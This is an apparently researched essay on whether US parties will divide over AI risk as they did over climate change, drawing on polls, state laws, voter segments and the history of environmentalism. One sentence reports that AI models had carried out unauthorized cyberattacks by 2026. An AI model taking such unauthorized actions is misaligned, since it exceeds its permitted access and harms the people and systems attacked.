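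State legislatures have already voted on narrower AI rules. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) examines four that became law between 2019 and 2022. In 2019, with support from both parties, Illinois required employers to get applicants' consent before using AI to assess video interviews. Two years later, legislators proposed that employers who relied only on AI to choose whom to interview in person should report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state. The proposal had no enforcement provisions, yet a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it.

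The researchers also surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022. About two thirds wanted to start regulating AI right away, with no significant difference between the parties. But 67 percent of Democrats preferred formal regulation to looser oversight, compared with 38 percent of Republicans. Only about 2 percent of the legislators who received the survey responded, so these figures are rough. Still, the results match the pattern on climate, where the parties agreed there was a problem long before they had to agree on a rule.

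A stricter rule can divide the parties less than a milder one. In 2021 Colorado passed a bill on a party-line vote that made insurers test their pricing software for discrimination. A year later it paused purchases of facial recognition tools by schools and the police, and that bill won more Republican votes. Ten insurance associations had testified against the insurance bill or asked for major changes. Only two witnesses opposed the facial recognition bill, and six academics supported it.

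Businesses can also lead Republicans to support regulation. In 2019 Idaho's Republican-controlled legislature voted unanimously to open up the software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. The bail industry had helped draft the bill because release without bail threatened its business. Any industry that expects to lose from AI has a similar reason to ask for rules.

AI developers have not settled on one party. Their super PACs fund campaigns in both parties and on both sides of the argument over regulation, although the largest donors to the network that wants light regulation give mostly to Republicans. Jacobson and colleagues note that developers' lobbying has become more coordinated. None of the four laws they studied dealt with catastrophic risk, so those laws are better evidence of how parties divide over AI rules in general than of which rules on AI risk would divide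 them.

### The counter-argument in conservative media

Some conservative media now present fear of AI as a Democratic trait. In PJ Media's *Something Very Strange Is Happening With Trump and AI Users* (2026), a columnist praised Trump as the only person "championing progress" and mocked Democrats for thinking that AI would kill everyone. He also wrote that leading Democrats were cheering for "pacing the frontier," a phrase from Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had published an essay calling for slower development earlier that month. Readers of the column would have seen a developer's warning presented as a Democratic position.

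The column was about a Rainey Center poll in which 54 percent of people who used AI every day approved of Trump and 45 percent disapproved. Among weekly users, disapproval was 35 points higher than approval. Daily users tend to be younger and probably differ from other people in other ways too, so the poll can't show that using AI makes anyone like Trump. But the columnist advised the Republican Party to advertise to daily users. A party that tried to win their votes would have a reason to make enthusiasm for AI part of its identity.

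Conservative think tanks mostly agreed about climate policy in the 1990s, but they disagree about AI. An essay in City Journal, the magazine of the conservative Manhattan Institute, calls for a "pro-AI majority" and argues that AI gives ordinary people and small firms abilities that only large organizations could once afford. It acknowledges public fears about jobs, energy, children and large technology companies, but does not discuss the loss of human control. The Institute for Family Studies, also conservative, campaigns against the federal pre-emption that the White House wants.

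Some scientists also dispute the case for concern about AI risk. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* quoted Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI who worked at Meta, who said in 2024 that people should have some idea of how to design a system smarter than a house cat before they rushed to control one smarter than humans. AI has advanced a great deal since then, but some experts still doubt that it will escape human control. Republicans regularly called climate skeptics as witnesses, but they have not yet done the same with these experts.

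If the parties divide over AI risk, the argument could spread faster than the one over climate did in the 1990s. In *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet* (2026), the historian Stephen Mihm links the growth of polarization to cable television. The number of national cable networks rose from 82 to 174 in the six years to 1998, he notes, so partisan media were still developing when climate began to divide voters. Today they are well established. Mihm also suggests that chatbots could reduce polarization because they tend to repeat the consensus view, but he has only early evidence for this.

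### AI and older party disputes

Politicians could fit climate change into their existing argument over environmental regulation. Advanced AI is connected to several disputes that already divide the parties, some much more strongly than others.

#### "Woke" software

"AI safety" originally meant preventing a powerful system from turning against people. After ChatGPT came out, companies used the term for guardrails, the limits that stop a chatbot from producing lies, slurs or dangerous instructions. Poorly designed guardrails could produce absurd results, such as pictures of America's founding fathers as Black men. Axios reports that Elon Musk and others on the right took such results as evidence that AI companies were "woke," a dismissive term for left-wing views on race and gender, and began to associate safety with censorship.

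The term "AI safety" covers both concern about chatbots' politics and concern that AI could help a terrorist build a weapon, so politicians can dismiss both at once. Yet someone who dislikes a chatbot's politics has no particular reason to doubt the weapons risk. In Paris in 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity rather than AI safety. The administration also renamed the government's AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

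The state laws show how much this connection can matter. Supporters of the Idaho bill first argued that software used in pretrial release decisions could be racially biased, and opponents denied it. After the Republican sponsor stressed the public's right to see how the software worked, and legislators removed a requirement to show that it was free of bias, nobody voted against the bill. In Illinois and in the Colorado insurance debate, supporters argued mainly about racial bias, and the parties divided.

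Most bills on AI risk in Congress avoid this problem, since they deal with audits, incident reports and emergency shutdowns. The association between AI risk and "woke" software therefore looks less likely to divide the parties than it did in 2024, though a single bill that combined bias rules with safety tests could revive that association.

#### Energy and climate

Data centers are now the most direct link between AI and climate. In June 2026, New York's legislature passed a one-year halt on permits for large data centers, according to City Journal. Maine's legislature passed a similar measure, but the governor vetoed it. In Georgia, opposition to data centers in October was 32 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans.

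Many Republicans also oppose data centers, usually because of electricity bills, noise or the loss of land. Before the midterms, the Cook Political Report polled voters in 37 closely contested House districts and found that 63 percent opposed a data center in their community and 28 percent favored one (Common Dreams, *Major Swing District Poll Shows Voters Loathe AI Giants*). Opposition that broad must include many Republicans.

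Agreement on AI risk could weaken if campaigners merge the issue with opposition to data centers. Blocking data centers would also slow the training of frontier models, and Sanders has proposed both a halt to data centers and a ban on superintelligence. If voters come to see the two as one cause, the party gap on AI risk, which was 11 points in the September poll for Politico, could move closer to the gap on data centers.

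#### Labor

Job losses worry voters of both parties. In the survey by Toscano and Stone, 27 percent of voters were fairly or very worried that AI would take their job within two years, compared with only about one in five of those with a college degree. Republicans now win most voters without a degree, which gives the party a reason to take job losses seriously, as Hawley already does. When the researchers showed people a statement of his without his name, 44 percent agreed that AI works "against the working man."

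Politicians are more divided over the remedies than over the problem. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), based on surveys from 2022 and 2023, found that Republican officials were less supportive than Democrats of regulating AI in general, retraining workers who lose their jobs to AI, and taxing companies that use robots.

Democrats may see more to gain. In a Data for Progress survey of 447 swing voters, a ban on using people's personal data in AI systems that set wages or prices ranked among the top three reasons to vote for a Democrat, according to The New Republic's *Poll: Swing Voters Want Progressive Populism* (2026). A Democrat who campaigns on that promise could win votes without mentioning catastrophe, but voters might start to see controlling AI as a Democratic idea.

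#### Rivalry with China

Competition with China did not divide the two parties' voters on AI in 2024. *What voters want on AI from Trump* (2024) reports that 48 percent of Trump's voters and 48 percent of Biden's put protecting Americans from AI's harms ahead of beating China. By September 2026, Trump's voters were noticeably more eager than others to keep America's lead in AI. The polls used different questions, so they don't show exactly how far opinion moved.

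Military AI divided politicians earlier. In the survey by Jacobson and colleagues, 65 percent of Democratic state legislators thought the risks of autonomous weapons outweighed the benefits, compared with 29 percent of Republicans.

Republicans can oppose strict rules without denying that AI is dangerous by arguing that a pause would leave the danger in place and give China control of it. Senators of both parties made a similar argument about developing countries before Kyoto. They were objecting to the remedy, and the parties could probably have kept disagreeing about that without disputing climate science. Rivalry with China therefore seems more likely to split the parties over slowing AI development than over whether the risk is real.

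Rivalry with China doesn't unite Republicans either. Dean Ball, who led the writing of Trump's AI Action Plan and later left the White House, said in Politico's *Poll: Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) that most Republican voters did not accept that having no regulation was best.

### How much AI matters to voters

The climate case shows that an issue can divide partisans without being one of their top concerns, as long as they have heard the argument. Strong partisans moved apart on global warming in 1997, even though most Americans did not consider it a very serious problem.

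AI passes that test. More than half of voters in the NBC exit poll called AI and data centers crucial or a major factor in their vote, though almost nobody in another poll named them as the most important factor. Toscano and Stone found that 38 percent of parents registered to vote worried about AI's effect on their children's job prospects, while 21 percent worried about the effect of climate change on their children's future.

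Much of this attention goes to jobs and electricity bills, so AI risk is less salient than AI in general. But Trump's "hoax" post and the warnings from AI company employees brought the possibility of catastrophe into the midterm campaign, and voters who follow politics will have heard both.

### What party labels do to opinion

Polls usually describe an AI safeguard without telling people which party supports it. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) did the same and found negligible differences between the parties. Voters of both parties wanted the most powerful systems built only if people could shut them down. A bill in Congress will have sponsors with party labels, and experiments can test whether those labels change people's views.

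Toscano and Stone ran one of the few experiments that combine party labels with AI policy. They told each person that either the Democratic or the Republican candidate in their district held one of three positions:

- AI companies should be legally liable for harm to children.
- The federal government should limit state regulation of AI.
- The government should speed up permits for power plants that supply data centers.

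They then asked whether this made the person more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Each person saw only one of the six combinations, chosen at random, so the researchers could compare responses to the same position under different labels.

Supporting liability for harm to children helped candidates of both parties, especially with their own side's voters. Supporting limits on state AI laws badly hurt Republican candidates in the 17 states where Trump had done best, among both Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning voters. In the states where Trump had done worst, Republican-leaning voters favored Republican candidates who supported such limits. Democratic-leaning voters strongly opposed candidates who wanted faster permits for power plants, while Republican-leaning voters nationwide were close to neutral.

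In this experiment, a Republican label did not make strict rules unpopular with Republicans. But protecting children is perhaps the least controversial reason to regulate AI, and none of the three positions dealt with catastrophic risk. People also often misjudge what would change their vote. And the researchers attached the label to a candidate, so they measured whether a position helped that candidate, not whether the label changed anyone's opinion of the policy.

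A larger experiment left out party labels. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026, *Governing Artificial Intelligence*) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries, including 2,012 Americans. They asked people to choose between pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI. The proposals differed in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. People were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. Preferences did not clearly differ between people on the left and people on the right.

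That result combines seven countries with very different politics, so it could hide a division among Americans. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) used a 2023 survey of 1,506 people in Germany and found that support for legal requirements on AI depended strongly on political alignment. The two studies suggest that ideology need not determine views on AI rules, but already matters in some countries.

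In an experiment for *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), researchers told some Americans that Democratic candidates had used AI deceptively and others that Republican candidates had, to see whether people would excuse their own side. *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, an experiment that ran from August to November 2026, prompted people to think about different parts of their identity, such as their economic position, before they divided $100 among organizations that deal with AI's effects.

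None of these experiments compares reactions to the same AI risk bill with and without a party's endorsement. Merkley and Stecula ran a similar experiment on climate, and Republicans became more skeptical after reading that Democratic politicians accepted the science. If an endorsement from Sanders made Republicans doubt that AI was dangerous, the agreement in today's polls would be fragile. If it only made them dislike his bill, they might support it under another sponsor.

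### Groups that cut across the parties

Voters in the same party disagree sharply about AI companies. For *The New Politics of American Business* (2026), the polling firm Echelon Insights surveyed 1,029 likely voters in January about their views of 13 industries, then sorted people with similar answers into seven "tribes." The last two columns of the table show net favorability, the percentage with a favorable view minus the percentage with an unfavorable one.

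| Tribe | Share of voters | 2024 presidential margin | AI companies | Data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Green Right | 17% | Trump +56 | −33 | −21 |
| Center-Right Abundance | 17% | Trump +50 | +56 | +51 |
| Aggressive Deployers | 13% | Trump +6 | +84 | +76 |
| Industry Pragmatists | 12% | Harris +4 | −65 | −31 |
| Passive Youth | 18% | Harris +23 | −27 | −17 |
| Old School Greens | 10% | Harris +50 | −91 | −75 |
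| Center-Left Abundance | 12% | Harris +82 | −6 | −20 |

The two most Republican tribes, Center-Right Abundance and the Anti-Green Right, voted almost identically in 2024 but are 89 points apart on AI companies. Center-Right Abundance trusts most industries, while the Anti-Green Right is older, more rural and wary of new technology. On the Democratic side, Old School Greens and Center-Left Abundance are 85 points apart.

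These differences are partly a product of the method, because Echelon used people's answers about AI companies to form the tribes. The smallest tribe also contains only about 100 people. The overall party figures differ less. Democrats' net view of AI companies was −15, compared with −9 for all voters. Still, the survey shows that each party contains many voters who like AI companies and many who don't.

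City Journal uses the tribes to show how AI's supporters could build a majority. Aggressive Deployers and Center-Right Abundance make up 30 percent of voters, and winning over Center-Left Abundance would bring the total to 42 percent. Supporters would then need less than half of Passive Youth, a mostly female group of younger voters.

AI's critics could do the same arithmetic. Setting aside the two enthusiastic tribes and Center-Left Abundance, the three tribes with the worst opinions of AI companies are Old School Greens, Industry Pragmatists and the Anti-Green Right. Together they contain 39 percent of voters, and adding Passive Youth would bring the total to 57 percent.

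That majority would be hard to hold together, because its members agree on little else. Net favorability of solar energy is +66 among Old School Greens and −54 among the Anti-Green Right. A politician who attacked data centers for their carbon emissions would please the first group and might lose the second, while one who talked about electricity bills could keep both. Whether opposition to AI becomes partisan may therefore depend as much on which arguments critics choose as on how many people oppose it.

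The Democrats elected in November face a similar problem. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats’ midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, 2026) describes their voters as united against Trump but split over the issues that matter most.

The survey's tribes are a better guide to the politics of the AI industry than to views of AI risk, because a voter can like AI companies and still fear what they are building. The survey also predates the warnings and campaign arguments of the summer and autumn.

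### Are the parties dividing faster than they did on climate?

The party gap on Pew's question about AI in daily life went from −13 points in 2023 to +7 in 2026, a change of 20 points, or almost 7 a year. In Gallup's surveys, the party gap in worrying "a great deal" about climate change grew from 14 points in 2000 to 49 in 2017, or about 2 points a year. On these figures, the party gap on AI has moved more than three times as fast as the gap on climate change did.

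Chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two rates. If each Pew survey reached about 5,000 adults, sampling error could plausibly put the true change up to 5 points above or below the measured 20. Gallup's surveys of about 1,000 adults might include only 350 people from each party, so the margin of error on its 35-point change is about 10 points. Allowing for these errors, the change is still roughly 5 to 8 points a year for AI and 1.5 to 2.6 points a year for climate.

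The choice of dates matters more. The climate gap grew unevenly, and an average over 17 years hides its fastest periods. In McCright and Dunlap's figures, the gap on Gallup's question about whether the effects of warming had begun grew 17 points in three years, from 24 in 2007 to 41 in 2010. That is almost as fast as the recent change on AI. If the AI comparison starts in 2021 instead of 2023, the change is 21 points in five years, or about 4 a year.

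The questions also measure different things. Pew asks people to weigh concern against excitement, so someone can move into the "more concerned" group just by losing enthusiasm. Gallup asks only about worry, and "a great deal" is its strongest answer. Pew's question covers AI in general, so it can't show how quickly the parties are dividing over AI risk.

Finally, the AI gap changed direction. Republicans were at first more concerned than Democrats by 13 points, and after a 20-point shift Democrats were more concerned by 7. On climate, Democrats were already more worried in 2000, so the later shift widened an existing gap.

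The parties' views on AI appear to be diverging about as fast as their views on climate did in some of the fastest years, but the gap is still small. Two more years like the last one would widen it to 19 points.

### What works against a split

The AI industry's warnings about its own products are one obstacle to a partisan split. Climate policy had no such obstacle in the 1990s, when most fossil fuel groups publicly disputed the danger. Several heads of AI companies, by contrast, say openly that their products could cause a catastrophe. Voters who trust business more than government may take that seriously, and it is harder to accuse environmentalists or Democrats of inventing a danger that the people selling the product describe themselves.

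Critics can answer that companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful, or to win rules that smaller competitors can't afford. The PJ Media column also shows how easily a writer can attribute a developer's warning to Democrats. So far this seems to have had little effect on opinion of Anthropic, which Republicans and Democrats viewed almost equally favorably even after its dispute with the Trump administration.

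People have also seen AI cause harm already, whereas in 1997 climate scientists were mostly describing future damage. By 2026 AI models had carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, and families had blamed chatbots for suicides. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally were especially keen to put safety first. The researchers compare this to nuclear power, where accidents have changed public opinion. If experience shapes views of AI more than ideology does, a serious incident could raise concern in both parties.

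The parties can disagree even when harm is visible. Americans divided by party over Covid-19 within months, while thousands were dying of it. The parties would also have reasons to disagree about who was to blame for an AI disaster. The incidents so far may do more to keep people from dismissing AI risk altogether than to unite the parties behind a law.

The populist right is probably the strongest obstacle to a partisan split, because climate activists never had an ally like it. City Journal, which advocates faster adoption of AI, counts part of the right among AI's most determined opponents and lists their concerns as children's safety, social disorder and the power of large technology companies. Hawley, Bannon and DeSantis give these voters Republican leaders to follow. In the experiment by Toscano and Stone, Republican candidates lost the most support for backing pre-emption in strongly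 Republican states, where the main threat to an incumbent often comes from a primary.

Most of these voters' objections concern what AI companies are doing now. In the same survey, 70 percent of voters thought a company should pay major penalties if its AI persuaded a depressed teenager to commit suicide, and 69 percent thought so if its AI went out of control and shut down a power plant. The nearly equal figures suggest that people who want companies held responsible for familiar harms may also accept rules against catastrophic ones. But a limit on what a company may build could be expensive even for a careful company that would pay little in penalties. Hawley's voters have not yet had to choose between such a limit and a Republican president who opposes it.

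## Could the climate division have been avoided, and can one over AI?

Jeffrey Heninger thinks the parties did not have to divide over the environment. He wrote *Why Did Environmentalism Become Partisan?* (2024) to find out how people worried about AI could avoid the same outcome. He begins by pointing out how unusual the American division is. AI Impacts' *Environmentalism in the United States Is Unusually Partisan* cites a 2023 Gallup comparison of 24 issues, in which whether to put the environment ahead of energy development tied with government health care for the widest party gap. The same year, Pew asked which of 21 goals should be a top priority for the president and Congress. The party gaps on the environment and climate change were 47 and 46 points, about ten points wider than on any other goal.

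Other rich countries are less divided over climate change than the United States. In 2021 Pew asked people in 17 rich countries whether they would change how they live and work to reduce the effects of climate change. The gap between left and right was almost twice as wide in the United States as in any other country surveyed. Britain, France, Spain, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore had no significant gap, although party conflict in general is about as intense in France and South Korea as in the United States.

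The American gap had also closed once before, by the end of the 1980s. In the late 1970s Democrats were about 10 points more likely than Republicans to tell the General Social Survey that the government spent too little on the environment. Concern rose in both parties during the 1980s, but faster among Republicans.

Heninger concludes that particular people's choices caused the division, not belief in small government, which Republicans held just as firmly under Reagan. In the summary *Environmentalism's Partisanship*, he argues that environmentalists and climate scientists allied with Democrats and neglected Republicans "who were still receptive at the time." Democrats then backed flawed measures, chiefly the 1993 energy tax and the Kyoto Protocol, which gave fossil fuel companies a chance to ally with Republicans.

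### Were Republicans still open to persuasion?

A critic on the online forum LessWrong wrote a mock peer review of Heninger's report and would have rejected it. The critic objected that Heninger rules out other explanations and accepts the one left, which works only if his list is complete. The list may omit a serious candidate: perhaps environmentalists and fossil fuel producers had irreconcilable interests, and both were strong enough to win over a party. The clash would then have come in the 1990s because that was when governments first proposed measures that could badly hurt the producers. If so, a better-designed tax would have met just as much resistance, and a true carbon tax might have met more, because it would have hit coal harder.

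The critic also found little evidence that Republicans were open to an alliance, or that environmentalists had ignored them. There is some evidence of both. Claudine Schneider and Robert Stafford, both Republicans, introduced climate bills, and Newt Gingrich cosponsored Schneider's. William Reilly, who ran the EPA under George H. W. Bush, recalled that Bush got no credit from environmentalists for the Clean Air Act amendments, which is close to the missed alliance Heninger describes. But the four Republican senators who spoke for the climate treaty in 1992 all liked it because it had no binding limits. Republicans were willing to pay for research, but there is much less evidence that they would have accepted a costly limit on carbon dioxide.

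Climate campaigners later had a famous Republican ally in John McCain, but his cap-and-trade bill won only six Republican votes in 2003. Bob Inglis, a Republican congressman from South Carolina who supported a carbon tax, lost a primary runoff in 2010 by more than two to one, although he had annoyed conservatives on other issues too. By then, allying with climate campaigners was politically dangerous for a Republican. It is much harder to say whether a Republican as committed to the issue as Al Gore could have changed the party's course in 1990, and campaigners could not have created such a politician themselves.

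Heninger also blames "mission creep," meaning that environmental groups took up other liberal causes such as abortion rights. He can't date most of these positions exactly, but thinks the groups adopted them in the 1990s or 2000s. Groups that had already lost their Republican allies had less reason to avoid other Democratic causes, so mission creep may be partly a result of the division. The political scientist Dave Karpf describes American environmentalism as deeply pragmatic for most of its history, which makes it harder to believe that campaigners gave up an alliance they could easily have kept.

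### Britain and the ozone layer

Britain is the most useful foreign comparison, because its Conservatives shared the Republicans' belief in free markets and supported climate policy for much longer. Margaret Thatcher called for international action on climate at the United Nations in 1989. In 2005 the campaign group Friends of the Earth recruited a member of Parliament from each of the three main parties, including a former Conservative environment secretary, to present its climate bill. This is roughly what Heninger wishes American environmentalists had done. David Cameron, who became Conservative leader that year, took up the cause. In 2008 the Labour government's Climate Change Act, which set binding limits on emissions, passed the House of Commons with only a handful of votes against.

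British Conservatives could also speak against coal without hurting many supporters, because the state owned the coal industry until 1994 and most miners voted Labour. The other six places without a gap in Pew's survey import nearly all of their coal, oil and gas. The survey therefore fits a clash of interests about as well as it fits Heninger's explanation. France is also a doubtful comparison because its far right may be a different kind of right. A comment on *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship* points out that the French far right, which broadly supports environmentalism, also supports legal abortion and gun control.

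The British agreement has not lasted either. In October 2025 the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Climate Change Act. Her party was losing voters to Reform UK, which opposes the country's emissions target. Still, courting both parties seems to have given Britain 17 years of binding climate law before one of its two traditional governing parties turned against it, much more than the United States got.

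In the ozone case, the cost of the remedy seems to have mattered more than the choice of allies. The Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously, partly because chemical companies expected to sell substitutes for CFCs. In 1995, after Republicans took control of Congress, Representative Tom DeLay of Texas introduced a bill to repeal the ban on making CFCs, and some of his colleagues questioned the science. The bill did not pass. By then companies had invested in the substitutes and were selling them.

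Some of those substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. In December 2020 Congress required an 85 percent cut in HFCs over 15 years, and Trump signed the law. Its Senate sponsors were Tom Carper, a Delaware Democrat, and John Kennedy, the Louisiana Republican who later proposed a company-run kill switch for AI. In August 2022 every Republican senator voted against the largest climate law in American history. A month later, 21 of them voted for an international treaty amendment on HFCs, which the Senate approved 69 to 27.

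American manufacturers wanted the HFC treaty because they already had replacements to sell abroad. A large minority of Republican senators voted to limit this greenhouse gas, even though the country was as divided over climate as it had ever been. The vote is good evidence for the critic's view that interests mattered more than alliances. It also suggests that some laws can pass even when voters are divided.

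### What the division cost climate policy

Heninger argues that the division gained environmentalists nothing. In 1990, more than 70 percent of each party's voters wanted the government to spend more on the environment. Over the next two decades, support held roughly steady among Democrats but fell sharply among Republicans, so it fell overall. AI Impacts acknowledges that support for government spending in general also fell in the early 1990s, so part of the drop may have had little to do with the environment. In Gallup's polling on global warming, which starts later, support was roughly flat from 2001 to 2021.

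He also counted major environmental laws and amendments since 1945, and found that Congress passed far more of them from the 1960s to the 1980s than before or after. The Senate unanimously approved four environmental treaties in the 1970s and 1980s, but never approved another four that presidents signed between 1989 and 2001. The count of laws is a rough measure, because the first laws on air, water and waste created a framework that later Congresses could leave alone or amend.

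Presidents have also reversed each other's climate decisions. According to a book review published by S-USIH, a society for American intellectual history, the United States is the only country to have left the Paris climate agreement and rejoined it. It joined under Obama, left under Trump in 2020, rejoined under Biden in 2021, and began leaving again when Trump returned to office in January 2025. A company deciding whether to build a power station that will run for 40 years can't rely much on any of those decisions.

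The best argument that partisan division can help climate policy is the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022. Democrats passed it through reconciliation without a Republican vote in either chamber, and Vice President Kamala Harris broke a 50–50 tie in the Senate. The act was expected to put about $370 billion into clean energy and other climate measures over ten years and to help bring U.S. emissions in 2030 to roughly 40 percent below their 2005 level. If Democratic voters had cared less about climate, the party would probably have used this rare chance to legislate on another issue. The bipartisan years from 1988 to 1992 produced nothing comparable.

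The alliance with Gore may also have been a reasonable choice that failed through bad luck. He lost the 2000 presidential election by 537 votes in Florida. If he had won, environmentalists might have had a president committed to their cause eight years before Obama.

But in July 2025, less than three years after the 2022 law passed, Republicans used the same procedure to repeal or shorten many of its tax credits, and this time Vice President JD Vance broke the tie. They ended the credits for electric cars that September and those for household solar panels and heat pumps at the end of the year. To qualify for a credit, new wind and solar farms had to begin construction by early July 2026 or start operating by the end of 2027. Credits for nuclear power, geothermal power and batteries mostly survived.

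Democrats had hoped that new factories in Republican districts would protect the law. In 2024, 18 House Republicans asked their Speaker to keep some of the credits, but only two voted against the 2025 bill. Some Republicans are still interested in climate policy but describe it in other terms. The Liberal Patriot's *The Slow Death of Green Industrial Policy* describes a bill by Republican senators Bill Cassidy and Lindsey Graham that would charge fees on imports based on the carbon emitted in making them. Cassidy's announcement did not contain the word "climate," and the main motive was rivalry with China.

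The division probably harmed climate policy a lot, mostly by making it unreliable. The harm looks smaller than Heninger suggests, because even before the division, the parties had never agreed to limit carbon dioxide. But the acid rain limits that both parties passed in 1990 are still law, and Democrats have no climate policy that has lasted as well.

### Allies in both parties, and bills that can't pass

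Heninger thinks the movement against AI risk resembles climate campaigning in the 1980s, when most people had not made up their minds. He mainly advises campaigners to find allies in both parties and not to abandon either one after a division begins. He also advises them to stay out of unrelated disputes, avoid badly designed bills that are likely to lose, and work on local issues, where party matters less. He warns against drawing strong conclusions from a single case.

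The advice about allies has the best support. It fits the British experience and Zaller's model, in which a party's voters need to hear a message from their own leaders before they accept it. People worried about AI also start in a better position than climate campaigners did after Kyoto, because Josh Hawley and Jay Obernolte are already sponsoring bills with Democrats.

The advice about bills is harder to follow. The energy tax hurt the Democrats who voted for it, but Republicans would probably have opposed Clinton's budget even without it, so the tax may not have done much to divide the parties. Supporters can also learn from a failed bill. After their cap-and-trade bill died in 2010, Democrats turned from limits to subsidies, which they managed to pass. Almost any binding limit on AI companies could fail while Trump is in office, so campaigners who took the advice literally would have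 to wait until January 2029. A vetoed bill with several Republican sponsors would probably do less to divide voters by party than a vote on Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence, which would make it easy for the parties to line up against each other.

Local campaigns against data centers have crossed party lines more easily, as Heninger would expect. But they are mostly about electricity, water and land, and a county can't do much about the risks of a model that a company trains in another state.

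### One cause or many

The forum essay *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause* argues that people who fear an AI catastrophe should keep quiet about unrelated political issues. It compares them to an astronomer who warns that an asteroid has a 50 percent chance of hitting the Earth, then keeps posting about zoning reform. People would begin to wonder how seriously she took the asteroid. Those who fear an AI catastrophe can't avoid arguing for AI treaties or for licensing AI companies, but they can avoid what the essay calls "hobby politics," such as immigration or the Middle East. The essay recommends that safety groups stay officially nonpartisan, that their public figures keep their opinions on other issues to themselves, and that both look for champions on the left and the right.

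The essay uses climate change as a warning. Campaigners had a message with universal appeal, about polar bears and the future of everyone's children, but the issue still divided the parties. The argument is plausible but rests on analogy. Nobody seems to have tested whether an activist's views on housing change what people think about AI risk. The closest evidence is Idaho's bill on pretrial software, which passed unanimously after legislators removed the part about bias. But that is one small bill, and campaigners can control what a bill contains more easily than what their allies say online.

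One reader replied that the left was the natural ally, since it already wanted to restrain AI companies. The reader thought that avoiding the left had led many people worried about AI to join AI companies, which ended up racing each other. Another answered that much of the left thinks AI is a scam and so doesn't believe it is powerful enough to be dangerous. Advocates also need support from both parties because, even after the Democrats' victory in November, most bills will need some Republican votes in the Senate and Trump's signature.

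*AI Safety Needs a Different Kind of Movement* recommends that campaigners go to town halls, unions and churches, and work with movements such as No Kings, which organizes protests against Trump. Churches and unions have many Republican members, but marching with No Kings would clearly signal to Republicans that fear of AI belongs to the other side.

There is better evidence that warnings of catastrophe alone won't bring many people into a movement. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Risk Communication for Public Mobilization* tested messages on 1,063 people. Warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, and warnings about human extinction had the least in every demographic group. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that a technical community raised the alarm before building a broad coalition that could turn people's anger into political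 action. It connects the lack of such a coalition to a violent attack that some opponents of AI celebrated and AI safety groups condemned.

A broad coalition may be better at stopping laws than at writing them. In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht, a fellow at the think tank Carnegie who writes about AI politics, describes how safety groups attacked a draft bill by Obernolte and Lori Trahan in the summer of 2026. The bill would have put the most ambitious state rules on frontier models into federal law and, in return, overridden many state laws on AI development. One group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, ran advertisements against Trahan that ignored the bill's safety rules and linked pre-emption of state laws to school shootings.

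Leicht thinks the groups waited because they expected better terms later and because they had joined with unions, child-safety campaigners and populists to protect state laws. Most of those allies would never trade state laws for rules about catastrophic risk. Trahan's rewrite of her later bill partly supports the decision to wait, because it would let states keep stronger laws. But if Obernolte doesn't accept the changes, the groups may end up with a stronger bill and no Republican sponsor.

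Leicht proposes setting up many separate safety organizations, each able to talk to a different part of American politics, from national security conservatives to left-wing populists. They could disagree about jobs or copyright and still support the same safety rules, and opponents would find it harder to attack them as one faction. Nobody has tried this on the scale he wants, and the groups might spend much of their money fighting each other.

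### Passing laws quietly

Another way to avoid a division is to keep voters from noticing the issue for as long as possible. Some political writers use "Secret Congress" to describe the idea that the parties cooperate most on bills few people are following. For example, the sponsors of the 2020 HFC law attached it to an enormous spending and pandemic relief bill, so Republicans could vote for it without having to defend a climate law.

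In *Seductive Salience*, Leicht argues that politicians attach prominent issues to whatever they already stand for. A politician like Sanders, who criticizes corporations, will treat AI as a problem of corporate power, and his success will then depend more on how voters feel about corporations than on whether his policy would make AI safer. Leicht considers that risk acceptable for a policy such as aid to workers who lose their jobs, because Congress would never pass it without public pressure. But he thinks safety rules for frontier models need too much precision to take the same risk. He wants experts and companies to settle early on a compromise for those rules, and to encourage politicians to campaign on something else.

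Leicht had made a related argument against a mass movement a year earlier, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*. He wrote that popular movements need a fixed demand and a visible measure of success. Road safety campaigners could change their demands, from seat belts to speed limits, because everyone could see whether fewer people were dying. AI risk has no equivalent of road deaths, and a limit designed for one generation of models can soon be useless. He expected supporters to drift toward causes with more appeal, such as inequality or the environment. He also thought that 99 senators had voted against the ban on state AI laws because they believed the public opposition was spontaneous, and that paid organizing would make the next wave of opposition easier to dismiss.

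One objection is that this keeps the public out of a decision that affects everyone, which Leicht admits worries him. He answers that voters elect representatives to work on hard problems and can judge the results at the next presidential election. Another problem is that AI companies can afford to have lobbyists in every quiet negotiation, while much of the other side's influence comes from public opinion.

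The survey that found little knowledge of AI among Americans, Germans and Italians also included an experiment, reported in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026). Reading political arguments about AI's economic effects changed which policies people preferred, but made them less likely to take political action, measured partly by signatures on real online petitions. Support for the most extreme petitions also fell, so opinion became less polarized. Campaigners may therefore get less mobilization from a political fight than they hope for, and their critics may be overestimating how quickly a fight divides people. However, the arguments were about jobs and the economy, and arguments about catastrophe could work differently.

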